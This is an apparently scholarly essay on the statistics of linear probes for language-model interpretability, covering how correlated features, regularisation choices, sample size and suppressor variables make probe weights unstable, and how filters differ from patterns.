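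However, the settled weights often had surprising signs. The mean and geometric mean of the atomic mass are strongly correlated, and both correlate with the temperature in the same direction, but their weights have opposite signs. In the particle data, the weights zigzag from one length scale to the next. One of the largest weights in the superconductor data belongs to the weighted mean of the atomic radius, which has a variance inflation factor of about 10,000, meaning that the other 80 features predict roughly 99.99% of its variance.

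Eigenvectors also explain why the weights zigzag. For two standardised features with correlation ρ, least squares divides the sum of the marginal slopes by 1 + ρ and their difference by 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.9 and the marginal slopes of 1.10 and 0.80 from the previous section, the sum of the weights is 1.9/1.9 = 1 and their difference is 0.3/0.1 = 3, so the weights are 2 and −1. In a longer row of similar features, the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues tend to change sign from one neighbour to the next, and least squares amplifies these eigenvectors most. More data would not remove the zigzags, because the differences between marginal slopes that least squares amplifies are real.

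*Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, counts the zigzags as a second kind of instability. That name is a bit misleading, because these weights barely change between large samples. They are better treated as an example of how a stable weight can still mislead.

The zigzags also may not be wrong. Sharma and colleagues want physically similar features to have weights of the same sign before interpreting them, but nothing in regression requires this. The gap between the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic masses grows with the spread of those masses, so opposite weights on the two may simply indicate that the spread matters. *Random lasso* (2011) makes a similar point about highly correlated variables with opposite effects, and gives the health effects of eating eggs as an example. The weights are correct partial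 coefficients, but it would be a mistake to read each one as the importance of its own feature.

### Ridge regression

A ridge penalty of λ adds λ to each eigenvalue that least squares divides by. With λ = 0.1 in the running example, the divisor for the sum goes from 1.9 to 2.0, which barely changes the sum of the weights. The divisor for the difference goes from 0.1 to 0.2, which halves the difference between the weights.

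*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) gives a formula for the weights of linear probes that predict a numerical value. Along each eigenvector of the activations' covariance matrix, the weight is the covariance with the target divided by the sum of the variance and the ridge penalty. If a direction with standard deviation s has nothing to do with the target, chance still gives it a sample covariance proportional to s. Least squares has no penalty, so it divides this covariance by s². The resulting weight is proportional to 1/s, so it tends to be larger when the activations vary less along that direction. A ridge penalty keeps the divisor from falling below a fixed amount, so the weight shrinks towards zero as s does.

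This stability comes at the price of bias. For the running example with n = 200 and a correlation of 0.9, we get:

| Penalty λ | Average weights on x₁ and x₂ | Standard error of each | Expected squared error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.16 | 1.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 and 0.04 | 0.15 | 1.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 and 0.23 | 0.09 | 1.021 |
| 1 | 0.37 and 0.28 | 0.03 | 1.156 |

Ding shows that some positive penalty always gives a lower total squared error across the weights than least squares does. The best penalty here is 0.01, which reduces the total by only about 9%. At 0.1, the standard error is almost half that of least squares, but the bias makes the total squared error more than two and a half times as large.

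Ridge regression does well when correlated features should have similar weights, because it pulls those weights together. *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* describes the extreme case, in which k identical features each get 1/k of the weight that one would get alone. With two identical features, ridge splits the weight equally in every sample, so the difference between the weights has no sampling variance. The data contain no information about that difference, and the penalty alone sets it to zero.

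In Bayesian terms, ridge regression is equivalent to assuming in advance that the weights come from a normal distribution centered at zero. If the features never vary along some direction, the data provide no information about the weights in that direction, so the uncertainty stays as large as it was before the fit. A researcher who only compares weights between samples would still see perfect agreement there, because ridge sets that component of the weights to zero in every fit.

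Sharma and colleagues also prove that their version of the inflation factor for ridge regression can't exceed 1/(4λ) for standardised features. A penalty of 0.1 therefore keeps it to at most 2.5, however correlated the features are. The largest factor stayed close to the bound over a wide range of penalties in their physics data and in several unrelated datasets, including ones on wine quality and the popularity of news articles. With a penalty of 0.1 and only ten examples per feature, the weights became much more stable and most of the zigzags disappeared. The signs now tended to follow the marginal correlations, which is expected because the penalty moves partial coefficients towards marginal ones.

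They warn that the penalty that predicts best need not be the best one for interpretation. The pattern of weights can change drastically with the penalty while the predictions stay nearly the same. The table shows a mild case of this. Between λ = 0 and λ = 0.1, the error on new data rises by about 1%, while x₂ goes from no weight to almost a quarter of the total. In one of Ding's simulations, the penalty that gave the best coefficient estimates was the worst of four for prediction.

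Researchers often choose the penalty for how well the probe predicts. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for example, tunes the ridge penalty of a logistic probe on a separate development set. This is reasonable for a probe that only has to classify sentences. Sharma and colleagues see no fundamental reason to prefer any one penalty for interpreting the weights, so it would be sensible to report how the weights change over a range of penalties that predict about equally well.

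The units of the features also matter in ridge regression. If we multiply a coordinate by 10, the probe can use it in the same way with a tenth of the weight, which reduces the penalty on that weight to a hundredth of its previous value. Rescaling therefore changes the predictions of ridge regression but not those of least squares. Two ridge probes with the same λ can have different directions, even after conversion to the same units, if only one was fit on standardised coordinates.

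### Lasso and elastic net

The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights instead of the sum of their squares. This sets many weights to exactly zero, which is useful for finding a handful of neurons that represent a concept, but it creates a new problem when features are correlated. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are identical and their weights add up to 1. The squared weights sum to 1 if one feature has all the weight and to ½ if the two share it equally, so the ridge penalty favours the equal split. The absolute weights sum to 1 in both cases and for every split in between, so the lasso penalty doesn't determine how the weight is divided. Ding notes that even when the lasso has several solutions, they all make the same predictions.

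If the features are similar but not identical, there is usually one solution, but small chance differences in the sample determine which features it includes. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) describes the choice as fairly arbitrary and says that small changes in the training data can alter it.

Whether the lasso drops one of two correlated features depends on their correlation, the amount of data and the size of the penalty, so the usual rule that it keeps one feature from each correlated group is too simple. For example, let the target be ½x₁ + ½x₂ plus noise, again with n = 200 and σ = 1, and let the lasso minimize half the mean squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of absolute weights. As long as both weights stay positive, the lasso subtracts the same amount from each least-squares weight, which leaves the noisy difference between them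 unchanged. One feature drops out when that difference is larger than the sum of the two weights after the subtraction, which is about 0.9. If the noise is normal, this happens in fewer than 1% of samples at a correlation of 0.9, in about 37% at 0.99 and in about 78% at 0.999. The two features are equally likely to be dropped.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, looked for this problem in the language model Gemma 3 4B. Across three datasets, their lasso probes for false answers selected 22 of 348,160 neuron features, counting repeats. Of these 22, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a feature the probe left out. At most a quarter of each selection also ranked near the top under a ridge penalty. This is consistent with lasso choosing arbitrarily among similar neurons. But Cavus and colleagues don't report how many unselected neurons have equally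 close partners, so it is hard to judge whether 19 of 22 is unusually high.

The elastic net adds the two penalties. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) explains that a strictly convex penalty, such as the squared one, tends to give correlated features similar weights, while the lasso penalty does not. The elastic net can still set weights to zero, but it tends to keep or drop correlated features as a group. In the example above, where the correlation is 0.999, adding a ridge penalty of 0.1 shrinks the noisy difference between the two weights by a factor of about 100, and the fit then keeps both features in practically every sample. The elastic net can also select more features than there are examples, which the lasso cannot.

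But the elastic net groups features that vary together, whether or not they have the same relation to the target. *When are novel methods for analyzing complex chemical mixtures in epidemiology beneficial?* makes this point about people's exposure to mixtures of chemicals, and adds that the selections can still be unstable. According to *Random lasso*, the elastic net also makes it harder to recover weights that really differ, especially in sign. If one of two correlated sparse autoencoder latents raised a truth score and the other lowered it, an elastic net might well hide their opposite effects.

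Sharma and colleagues conclude that feature selection should play a key role, and they mention using the lasso or removing features with very large inflation factors. These methods would make the remaining weights easier to estimate, but they wouldn't show which of two nearly identical features to keep.

### As many coordinates as examples

Having thousands of coordinates also makes a probe's weights unstable, even if the coordinates are unrelated in the population. Ding describes a simulation by the statistician David Freedman in which 50 columns of pure noise "explained" about half of the variance of an unrelated target across 100 examples.

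The same happens when we predict one coordinate of an activation from the others. With 5,000 sentences and 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates, the other 4,095 would predict about 82% of each coordinate's variance in the sample by chance. The average variance inflation factor would be about 5.5, slightly higher than it is for two features with a correlation of 0.9. Each weight would be about as noisy as the weight from a regression on one feature with 900 sentences. With 45,000 sentences, the factor would be 1.1.

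Predictions are no longer stable in this situation, because the small errors in so many uncertain directions add up. Emneby and colleagues predicted people's years of birth from activations in the language model Llama-2-7B, which also have 4,096 coordinates. They trained on 6,400 of 8,000 prompts. The least-squares probe had a squared error of 0.05 on the training prompts and 0.38 on the rest, a ratio of 7.6, while a ridge probe had errors of 0.27 and 0.28. For normally distributed features, the least-squares ratio should be about (n/(n − p))², where n is the number of training prompts and p is the number of coordinates. This gives 7.7 here, however the coordinates are correlated, so the overfitting is about what one would expect from the number of coordinates alone.

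As the number of examples falls towards the number of coordinates, the inflation factor goes to infinity. Once there are at least as many other coordinates as examples, every residual is normally zero, so the penalty or the solver determines the weights. This is the case with the 354 statements about Spanish words.

With a very small ridge penalty, the probe learns the shortest weight vector that fits the training data. Ding shows that this vector is always a weighted sum of the training examples, so it has no component in any direction absent from the training activations, even if the concept is strongly present in that direction. A new sample covers different directions, so the weights change even without noise in the labels.

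The weights can change a lot from one fit to the next. Suppose truth were an exact linear function of 4,096 independent coordinates with equal variance, and we trained two probes on separate sets of 354 statements. Each probe would recover only the part of the true weight vector that lies in the span of its own statements' activations, so the cosine similarity between the two probes would be about 0.09. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the probes would agree better if truth lay mainly along those high-variance directions. Correlation between coordinates can make a probe's direction more stable in this way, because it concentrates the activations in fewer directions, which every sample includes.

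Without a penalty, the weights also depend on the solver. Gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, can only add multiples of the training activations to them. If it starts from zero, it converges to the shortest least-squares solution. If it starts from random weights, the part of them orthogonal to all the training activations never changes. When some weight vector separates the two classes perfectly, an unpenalised logistic probe has no best solution, because making that vector longer always improves the fit, so the probe's weights depend on when the solver stops.

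Any positive ridge penalty on all the weights removes the dependence on the starting point. It makes the training loss strictly convex, so there is exactly one best weight vector, and a solver run to convergence reaches it from any starting point. Least squares also has a unique solution as long as no coordinate's residual is zero. In these cases the fit does not depend on the random seed. If a ridge-penalised probe gets different weights under different seeds, either the seed changed the data, for example by splitting the sentences differently, or the solver stopped too early.

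## How unstable are probe weights in language models, and is correlation the cause?

The cosines of 0.82 and 0.84 quoted at the start of the previous section come from 150 probes, one for each combination of 25 reasoning tasks, three layers and two models. Mehrafarin and Konstas had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step through each question, and saved the activation at every token the model wrote. They then ran the same question with a prompt that asked only for the answer, and replaced the activation at the prompt's last token with a saved one. They labelled the saved activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise, and the probes predict this label.

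The probes distinguish recovering activations from failed ones quite consistently. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random recovering activation above a random failed one, averages 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen. It typically varies by only about 0.01 between folds (fifths of the questions). The weights vary more between the five versions of each probe, each of which leaves out a different fold. The pattern, which Mehrafarin and Konstas get by multiplying the weight vector by the covariance matrix of the activations, is as stable as the difference of means, with a cosine of 0.99. The weight vector points well away from the pattern, with a median cosine of 0.30 in LLaMA and 0.23 in Qwen.

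### Overlapping training sets

A cosine of 0.82 sounds like mild instability, but any two versions of a probe share three of their four training folds. Suppose each weight vector is a fixed part plus noise, and the noise is an average of independent contributions from the four folds. The noise in two versions then has a cosine of 0.75, so even weights that were nothing but noise would appear to agree fairly well. If noise makes up a share u of the squared length of the vector, the cosine between two overlapping versions is 1 − u/4, and the cosine between probes with entirely separate training sets of the same size is 1 − u:

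| Vector | Overlapping sets (measured) | Separate sets (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights, LLaMA | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Probe weights, Qwen | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Difference of means, both models | 0.99 | 0.96 |

These estimates are rough, and probably too pessimistic, since the measured cosines are for the worst of ten pairs. Mehrafarin and Konstas also chose the penalty separately for each version, so some of the disagreement may come from the penalty rather than the questions. But there is clearly a lot of noise that the overlap doesn't show.

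Noise alone probably doesn't explain why the weights and the pattern differ. If the fixed part of LLaMA's weights pointed exactly along the pattern, noise on this scale would lower the cosine to about √0.28 = 0.53, but the observed cosine is 0.30. Some of the gap would therefore remain with unlimited data.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained ten logistic probes to detect toxic responses by a small Gemma 3 model, each on a separate sample of 500 examples. The average cosine between two probes was 0.25, and the pairs ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33. These cosines are far higher than chance, since two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.1. But each probe has a cosine of only about 0.5 with the direction that the average of many such probes would approach. The probes still worked well, and two that Wehner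 and Fritz had set aside reached an AUROC of 0.957 even after ordinary fine-tuning had changed the model.

Wehner and Fritz give three possible explanations for why the probes differ. The two more plausible ones are that the samples differ and that many directions in a large activation space classify about equally well. The third, that the probes converged to different local minima, can't be right for logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which has only one minimum.

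Bootstrap samples can hide noise in the same way as overlapping folds. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains probes on 32 pairs of examples, using activations with 2,048 coordinates, then retrains them on 200 bootstrap samples, each made by drawing 32 times from those pairs with replacement. It counts a direction as stable if the retrained probes have an average cosine above 0.8 with the original. But each sample contains only original pairs, about 64% of them on average. If the activations were all orthogonal to one another and the labels were random, the average cosine would still be about 0.7 to 0.8, depending on how much repeating a pair increases its influence on the probe. A threshold of 0.8 is therefore too low to rule out a direction that is mostly noise.

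Sometimes the weights hardly change. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fine-tuned a language model to play each of 30 characters and trained a new truth probe on each resulting model. The new probes had a cosine of about 0.97 with the original probe. However, the training statements were the same each time and the ridge penalty was strong. The result shows that the direction survives this kind of change to the network, but it doesn't show how much the direction would change with new statements.

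### Choosing among correlated neurons

With a lasso probe, the set of neurons with nonzero weight can change. Cavus and colleagues studied this for "hallucination neurons", a small set of neurons whose activity supposedly indicates that a model is giving a false answer. They asked Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. Their probe's features measure how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output.

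They repeated the selection on five bootstrap samples of each dataset and compared the resulting sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The similarity averaged 0.47 for general trivia, 0.69 for biomedical questions and 0.45 for questions from web searches. For two sets of ten neurons, 0.47 means that about six are the same. Random selections from 348,160 neurons would almost never overlap, so the probes' selections are partly reproducible. Selections from separate samples would probably overlap less, since bootstrap samples share many examples.

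Results on new datasets suggest that different neurons can carry much the same information. The probes for web-search and biomedical questions shared no neurons, yet the web-search probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the biomedical questions. The biomedical probe reached only 0.65 on the web-search questions.

This fits the earlier finding that 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron the probe left out. A more convincing test would check whether a neuron that drops out of a new fit is replaced by one it correlates strongly with, but Cavus and colleagues don't report this. They treat the weak overlap between the lasso selection and the largest ridge weights as a sign of correlation, but features on different scales could also cause it, because both penalties depend on the units.

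They conclude that the neurons are useful for detecting false answers but are not a unique location for them. This conclusion seems right whatever caused the instability.

### When the features themselves change

A probe on sparse autoencoder latents can also change because the autoencoder has changed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at a time. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

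The average latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs, and 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of them. But about 10% recurred in at most 5% of runs. Training for ten times as long reduced that share only to about 8%, where it seemed to level off.

As a group, these unstable latents had consistent structure. Their directions took up fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents, and the subspace they spanned in one run closely approximated the one they spanned in another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, but latents in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Only two independent directions fit in a plane, so many different sets of latents can reconstruct data in it about equally well. The researchers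 caution that this may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem doesn't cover this kind of instability, because it assumes a fixed set of features. Suppose we train a truth probe on the latents of one autoencoder and then do the same with another. Even a latent that recurs exactly could get a different weight, because some of the other latents in the regression have changed, as in Hoaglin's example. Training the probe on more sentences would not help. The effect may often be small, since unstable latents are active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and contribute little to the reconstruction. It could still matter for a probe that depends on a few rare latents.

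### How to test whether correlation is the cause

Probes on raw activations avoid the problem of changing features, but their weights could still vary for reasons besides correlation. The training set may be too small for the number of coordinates, the samples may contain different kinds of sentences, or the solver may have stopped early. Five checks can help tell these causes apart.

The first step is to refit the probe on disjoint samples, with the same layer, preprocessing and penalty each time. Dividing the data by question or topic is best, because it keeps near-copies of a sentence from ending up in two samples. Differences of means from the same samples are a useful comparison. Refitting on identical data is also worthwhile, because a ridge-penalised probe whose weights change when refitted on the same data has a solver problem.

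If correlation makes a least-squares probe unstable, its weight vectors should differ mostly along directions in which the activations hardly vary. To test this, we can standardise the coordinates, compute the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix, and project the difference between two weight vectors onto each eigenvector. Without standardising, a coordinate that barely varies would produce a low-variance direction even if it were uncorrelated with the others. Coordinates that vary little could also affect the figures from Mehrafarin and Konstas, who standardised the activations for training but then converted the weights back to the original units. This meant dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, which magnifies the noise in the weights of those coordinates.

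A ridge penalty changes where we should expect the differences. If both samples have roughly the same covariance matrix, the expected squared difference along an eigenvector with eigenvalue e is 2σ²/(n·e) for least squares. With a penalty of λ, it is

2σ²·e / (n·(e + λ)²)

This is largest where e equals λ. In units of 2σ²/n, the two formulas give:

| Variance along the direction (e) | Least squares | Ridge, λ = 0.1 |
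|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.83 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.10 |

For a penalised probe, it would be a mistake to look only at the directions with the lowest variance, because the penalty has already removed most of the noise there.

The third check is to increase the number of examples, n. Sampling noise in the weights should shrink as 1/√n. If the cosine between probes from separate samples is c, the ratio of squared noise to squared signal is (1 − c)/c, which should be proportional to 1/n. For Wehner and Fritz's probes, this ratio is 3 with 500 examples. If the rule held for them, the cosine would rise from 0.25 to 0.57 with 2,000 examples and to 0.84 with 8,000. If the difference between probes stopped shrinking as n grew, that would suggest a cause other than sampling noise, such as a difference in subject matter between the samples. But passing this check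 doesn't show that correlation is the cause, because all ordinary sampling noise shrinks this way.

Many researchers set the penalty λ through a parameter C, where λ = 1/(C·n) and n is the number of examples. If C stays fixed, the penalty weakens as the dataset grows, and the weights may settle more slowly than the rule predicts.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, come closest to testing this on language models. A concept activation vector is the weight vector of a probe that separates examples of a concept from random examples. They prove, under some technical conditions, that if the concept examples stay fixed, the vector's variance falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They also trained 50 probes at each of several values of N between 10 and 300, using image, tabular and text models, including BERT and SmolLM2-1.7B. They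 report that the variance fell roughly as 1/N throughout.

The fitted variance curves match the theory less well for logistic probes. For one layer of BERT, the curve is 4.02/N + 0.121. At N = 300 the first term is 0.013, so the constant is nine times as large, although in theory it should be zero. For differences of means in the same layer, the constant is almost zero. Most likely, 300 examples are too few for the theorem to describe a logistic probe on this many coordinates. The variance falls as N grows, but we can't yet say that it follows the 1/N rule.

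The fourth check compares the variation of each weight with its variance inflation factor. Given enough separate samples, we can measure this variation and see whether the variance formula from the previous section predicts it. (For a ridge probe, we need the penalised version of the formula, and for a logistic probe we also weight each example by p(1 − p).) We should estimate R² on a much larger dataset than the probe's training set. Otherwise R² may be high by chance, and we would mistake a shortage of data for correlation.

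We could test the role of correlation more directly by shuffling each coordinate separately among examples with the same label, which keeps the class means and variances but removes the correlations within each class. If the probe weights vary as much on the shuffled data as before, correlation isn't needed to explain the instability. If they become stable, the result is harder to interpret, because making thousands of coordinates independent would also make the classes much easier to separate. We would then have to adjust for the lower error.

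Finally, we can vary the ridge penalty. If correlation causes the instability, a mild penalty, well below the variance of the main directions, should make the weights much more stable while hardly affecting accuracy on new data. Greater stability alone isn't enough evidence, because any ridge penalty reduces noise. Wenkmann and Garreau found that stronger penalties made the weights less variable, but they tested this only on a small model of tabular data. In the same setting, changing the solver's random starting point made almost no difference, as one would expect for a penalised logistic probe.

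No published study appears to have run all five checks on probes of a language model. Sharma and colleagues ran several on physics data, using eigenvectors, inflation factors and a range of penalties. The language-model studies each cover only one or two. They show that probe weights can vary a lot between samples while differences of means barely change. Correlation between features would produce this result, but so would having too few independent examples.

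In the probes of Mehrafarin and Konstas, the effect of correlated features is hard to separate from the effect of having too few examples. For a task with 250 questions, each LLaMA probe has roughly 12,600 training activations, about three times as many as its 4,096 coordinates. But these come from only 200 questions, and activations from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. This correlation is between examples, not features, and it violates the variance formula's assumption that noise is uncorrelated across examples. The effective number of examples could easily be below 4,096. Their largest task, StrategyQA, has 2,290 questions, enough for ten separate samples of more than 200 questions each, so a first version of the full test would need no new data.

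## Why can a stable weight fall on a direction that carries no information about the concept?

More training data would remove the sampling noise from a probe's weights, but in the LLaMA probes of Mehrafarin and Konstas the weights would probably still point well away from the pattern. The standard explanation comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). In its example, channel 1 records a brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat, x₂ = d. Since x₁ − x₂ = s, the best weights are 1 and −1. The two weights are equal in size, although channel 2 contains none of the brain signal.

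Statisticians call channel 2 a suppressor. It has no association with the target by itself, but it gets weight because it cancels noise in another feature. In a language model, channel 1 might be a coordinate that responds to both truth and sentence length, and channel 2 one that responds only to length. A truth probe would subtract some of channel 2 from channel 1, even if the true and false sentences were equally long on average.

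### Twice the weight on the uninformative channel

Haufe and colleagues also give an example with numbers. Two classes have normally distributed activity in two channels. The class means are 1.5 and −1.5 in channel 1, and 0 for both classes in channel 2. Within each class, the variances are 1.02 and 0.15 and the covariance is −0.30. The best classifier here is linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the difference of means d = (3, 0) by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix W:

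W⁻¹d = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) / 0.063 ∝ (1, 2)

Channel 2 therefore gets twice the weight of channel 1, and this helps considerably:

| Score | Correlation with the label | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 0.83 | 7% |
| Channel 2 | 0.04 | 50% |
| Channel 1 + 2 × channel 2 | 0.92 | 1% |

The 0.04 comes from a finite sample. In the population the correlation is exactly 0, because the class means in channel 2 are equal.

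The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem gives the same result. With labels of +1 and −1, channel 2 has a marginal slope of 0. To find its partial slope, we residualise it on channel 1, which gives x₂ + 0.09x₁. This residual is correlated with the label only because it contains a little of channel 1. Its covariance with the label is 0.138 and its variance is 0.122, so the partial slope is 1.12. For channel 1, the residual is x₁ + 2x₂, which is the score of the best classifier. The classifier therefore uses channel 1 after removing the noise that channel 2 can predict, which lowers the variance within each class from 1.02 to 0.42.

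The omitted-variable formula shows what sets the suppressor's weight. Its marginal slope is zero, so

0 = w₂ + (slope of x₁ on x₂) × w₁

The slope of x₁ on x₂ is −2, so w₂ = 2w₁. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the general ratio for two such classes and shows that it depends only on the noise. The ratio w₂/w₁ is −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation of the noise in the two channels and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations.

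The factor of two depends on the units. If we doubled every value in channel 2, its weight would halve, but no change of units would make it zero. Per standard deviation, the weights are about 1.02 for channel 1 and 0.44 for channel 2.

More data wouldn't bring the weight on channel 2 to zero either. Its standard error falls from roughly 0.11 with 100 examples to roughly 0.01 with 10,000, but the weight converges to 1.12, so a significance test would give stronger evidence that it is nonzero. Haufe and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation with 64 channels arranged in a square, where one corner contained a distractor and no signal. All their classifiers put large weights on that corner, and these weights were highly stable across 100 simulated datasets.

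The weight on channel 2 is correct because channel 2 carries information about the class once we know channel 1, though it carries none by itself. Suppose channel 1 is 0, which alone leaves the classes equally likely. If channel 2 is 0.3, the noise in channel 1 is probably negative, so the signal underneath is probably positive. The probability of the positive class rises from 50% to about 99%.

Wilming and colleagues distinguish suppressors from confounders, which influence both the target and another feature. For example, a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one class is associated with the label, and a classifier that relies on it may fail on pictures without watermarks. A suppressor has no association with the label. The weights alone don't show whether a feature is a suppressor or a confounder.

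There is some disagreement about whether a suppressor counts as important. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count only if it is statistically dependent on the target. Wilming and colleagues show that several other measures also fail by that standard, including permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and records how much worse the predictions become. But giving a suppressor importance seems right if we want to know what the classifier relies on, because the classifier above would make more errors without channel 2.

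### Filters and patterns

The filter is the weight vector that best reads a concept out of activations, and the pattern is the direction in which activations move on average as the concept changes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes the pattern as a separate one-variable regression for each coordinate, and the filter as a single joint regression.

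The first kind of regression predicts coordinate h_j from the label y, with slope Cov(h_j, y)/Var(y). Together these slopes make up the pattern a. The joint regression predicts the label from all coordinates, and its least-squares weights are w = Σ⁻¹Cov(h, y), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Both formulas contain the same covariances with the label, so

w ∝ Σ⁻¹a and a ∝ Σw

For a balanced concept coded as +1 and −1, the pattern is ½d, the difference of means up to scale.

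In the two-channel example, Σ includes the gap between the classes, so the variance of channel 1 is 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27. The filter is (0.56, 1.12). Multiplying it by Σ gives 3.27 × 0.56 − 0.30 × 1.12 = 1.5 for channel 1 and −0.30 × 0.56 + 0.15 × 1.12 = 0 for channel 2, the suppressor.

The filter and the pattern have the same direction for every concept only if Σ is isotropic, meaning that the activations vary equally in all directions. For a single concept, they have the same direction if the pattern is an eigenvector of Σ. If the coordinates are uncorrelated but have different variances, each weight is the pattern's entry divided by that coordinate's variance. The directions then generally differ, but the filter and the pattern have the same signs and zeros, so there are no suppressors.

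Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, point out that the distractor largely determines the direction of the weights. If the data contain only a signal and one distractor, the weight vector must be orthogonal to the distractor and give the signal a score of 1. In two dimensions this leaves one solution:

| Signal direction | Distractor direction | Weights |
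|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (½, −½) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, −½) |

Changing the signal in the second row changes only the length of the weight vector, while changing the distractor in the third row rotates it. We could work out where the distractor is from the direction of the weights alone, but not where the signal is. If the noise is isotropic instead, no choice of direction cancels it, so the best weight vector points along the signal.

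A sparse autoencoder contains both kinds of vector. Fel and colleagues note that its encoder, which computes how active a latent is, works as a filter, and that its decoder, which writes the latent back into the activation, works as a pattern. They recommend using the encoder direction to detect a concept and the decoder direction to specify what the concept is.

### Converting weights into a pattern

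The relation a ∝ Σw lets us convert any linear probe into a pattern, using only its weights and a set of activations without labels. Haufe and colleagues prove that the result is unique under one assumption: whatever part of the activation the pattern leaves unexplained must be uncorrelated with the probe's score. (For several probes at once, the conversion also has to adjust for correlations between their scores.)

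This assumption is weak, because the conversion amounts to regressing each coordinate on the probe's score, and least squares always leaves a remainder uncorrelated with the score. We can therefore convert even a useless probe. A probe that reads only channel 2 converts to (−0.30, 0.15), which seems to locate the concept in both channels, although the score is pure noise. The converted pattern describes the score, so it describes the concept only as far as the score tracks the concept. For this reason, Haufe and colleagues suggest checking a probe's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern.

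For an unpenalised least-squares probe, the converted pattern is exactly the difference of means, up to scale. Someone who has the labels could therefore skip the probe. With a ridge penalty the match is only approximate. For the two-channel example, with unlimited data, we get:

| Penalty λ | Channel 2 weight ÷ channel 1 weight | Expected errors | The same ratio after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
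| 0 | 2.00 | 1.0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.8% | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 5.4% | −0.08 |
| Very large | 0 | 6.9% | −0.09 |

As the penalty grows, the converted pattern moves slightly away from the difference of means. For Mehrafarin and Konstas's penalised logistic probes, the median cosine between the two was still 0.99.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that regularisation doesn't make weights interpretable, though their own simulation suggests that it helps somewhat. The correlation between the weights and the true pattern was 0.44 for logistic regression without a penalty, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. Converting the weights into patterns worked much better, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. Their argument about sparsity is more convincing. A probe with only a few nonzero weights may still read out a signal that is present in many channels, so a sparse probe is not evidence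 of a sparse concept.

Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023) make the main objection to the conversion in *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction*. The pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions, so two probes that make the same predictions get the same pattern, whichever inputs they use. They trained two linear models to predict people's ages from brain scans. One could use only a box around the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the middle of the brain, and the other could use only one hemisphere. Both had an average error within 6% of the unrestricted model's. The two converted patterns looked very similar and highlighted large areas that the models could not use.

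This is a good reason to explain how a probe works using its weights, which show exactly what it computes, rather than a pattern. But it isn't a reason to doubt the pattern as a description of the data, since those other brain areas do change with age. The same would apply to a truth probe restricted to half of an activation's coordinates.

### From the probe to the difference of means

Filters and patterns are two points on a continuum. We can describe any direction v of length 1 by two numbers: R², the share of the label's variance that the projection onto v predicts, and V, the variance of the activations along v. Fel and colleagues use a family of directions from a statistical method called continuum regression, in which each direction maximises

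R² × V^γ

for some γ of zero or more. At γ = 0 only prediction matters, which gives the least-squares probe. As γ goes to infinity only variance matters, and the direction becomes the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most, whatever the labels.

The difference of means corresponds to γ = 1. If the class means differ by G along v, the projection's covariance with the label is G/2, so R² = G²/(4V) and R² × V = G²/4. This is largest when v points along the difference of means. In the two-channel example, the filter predicts the label better than the difference of means does (an R² of 0.84 against 0.69), but the activations vary much less along the filter's direction (a variance of 0.53 against 3.27).

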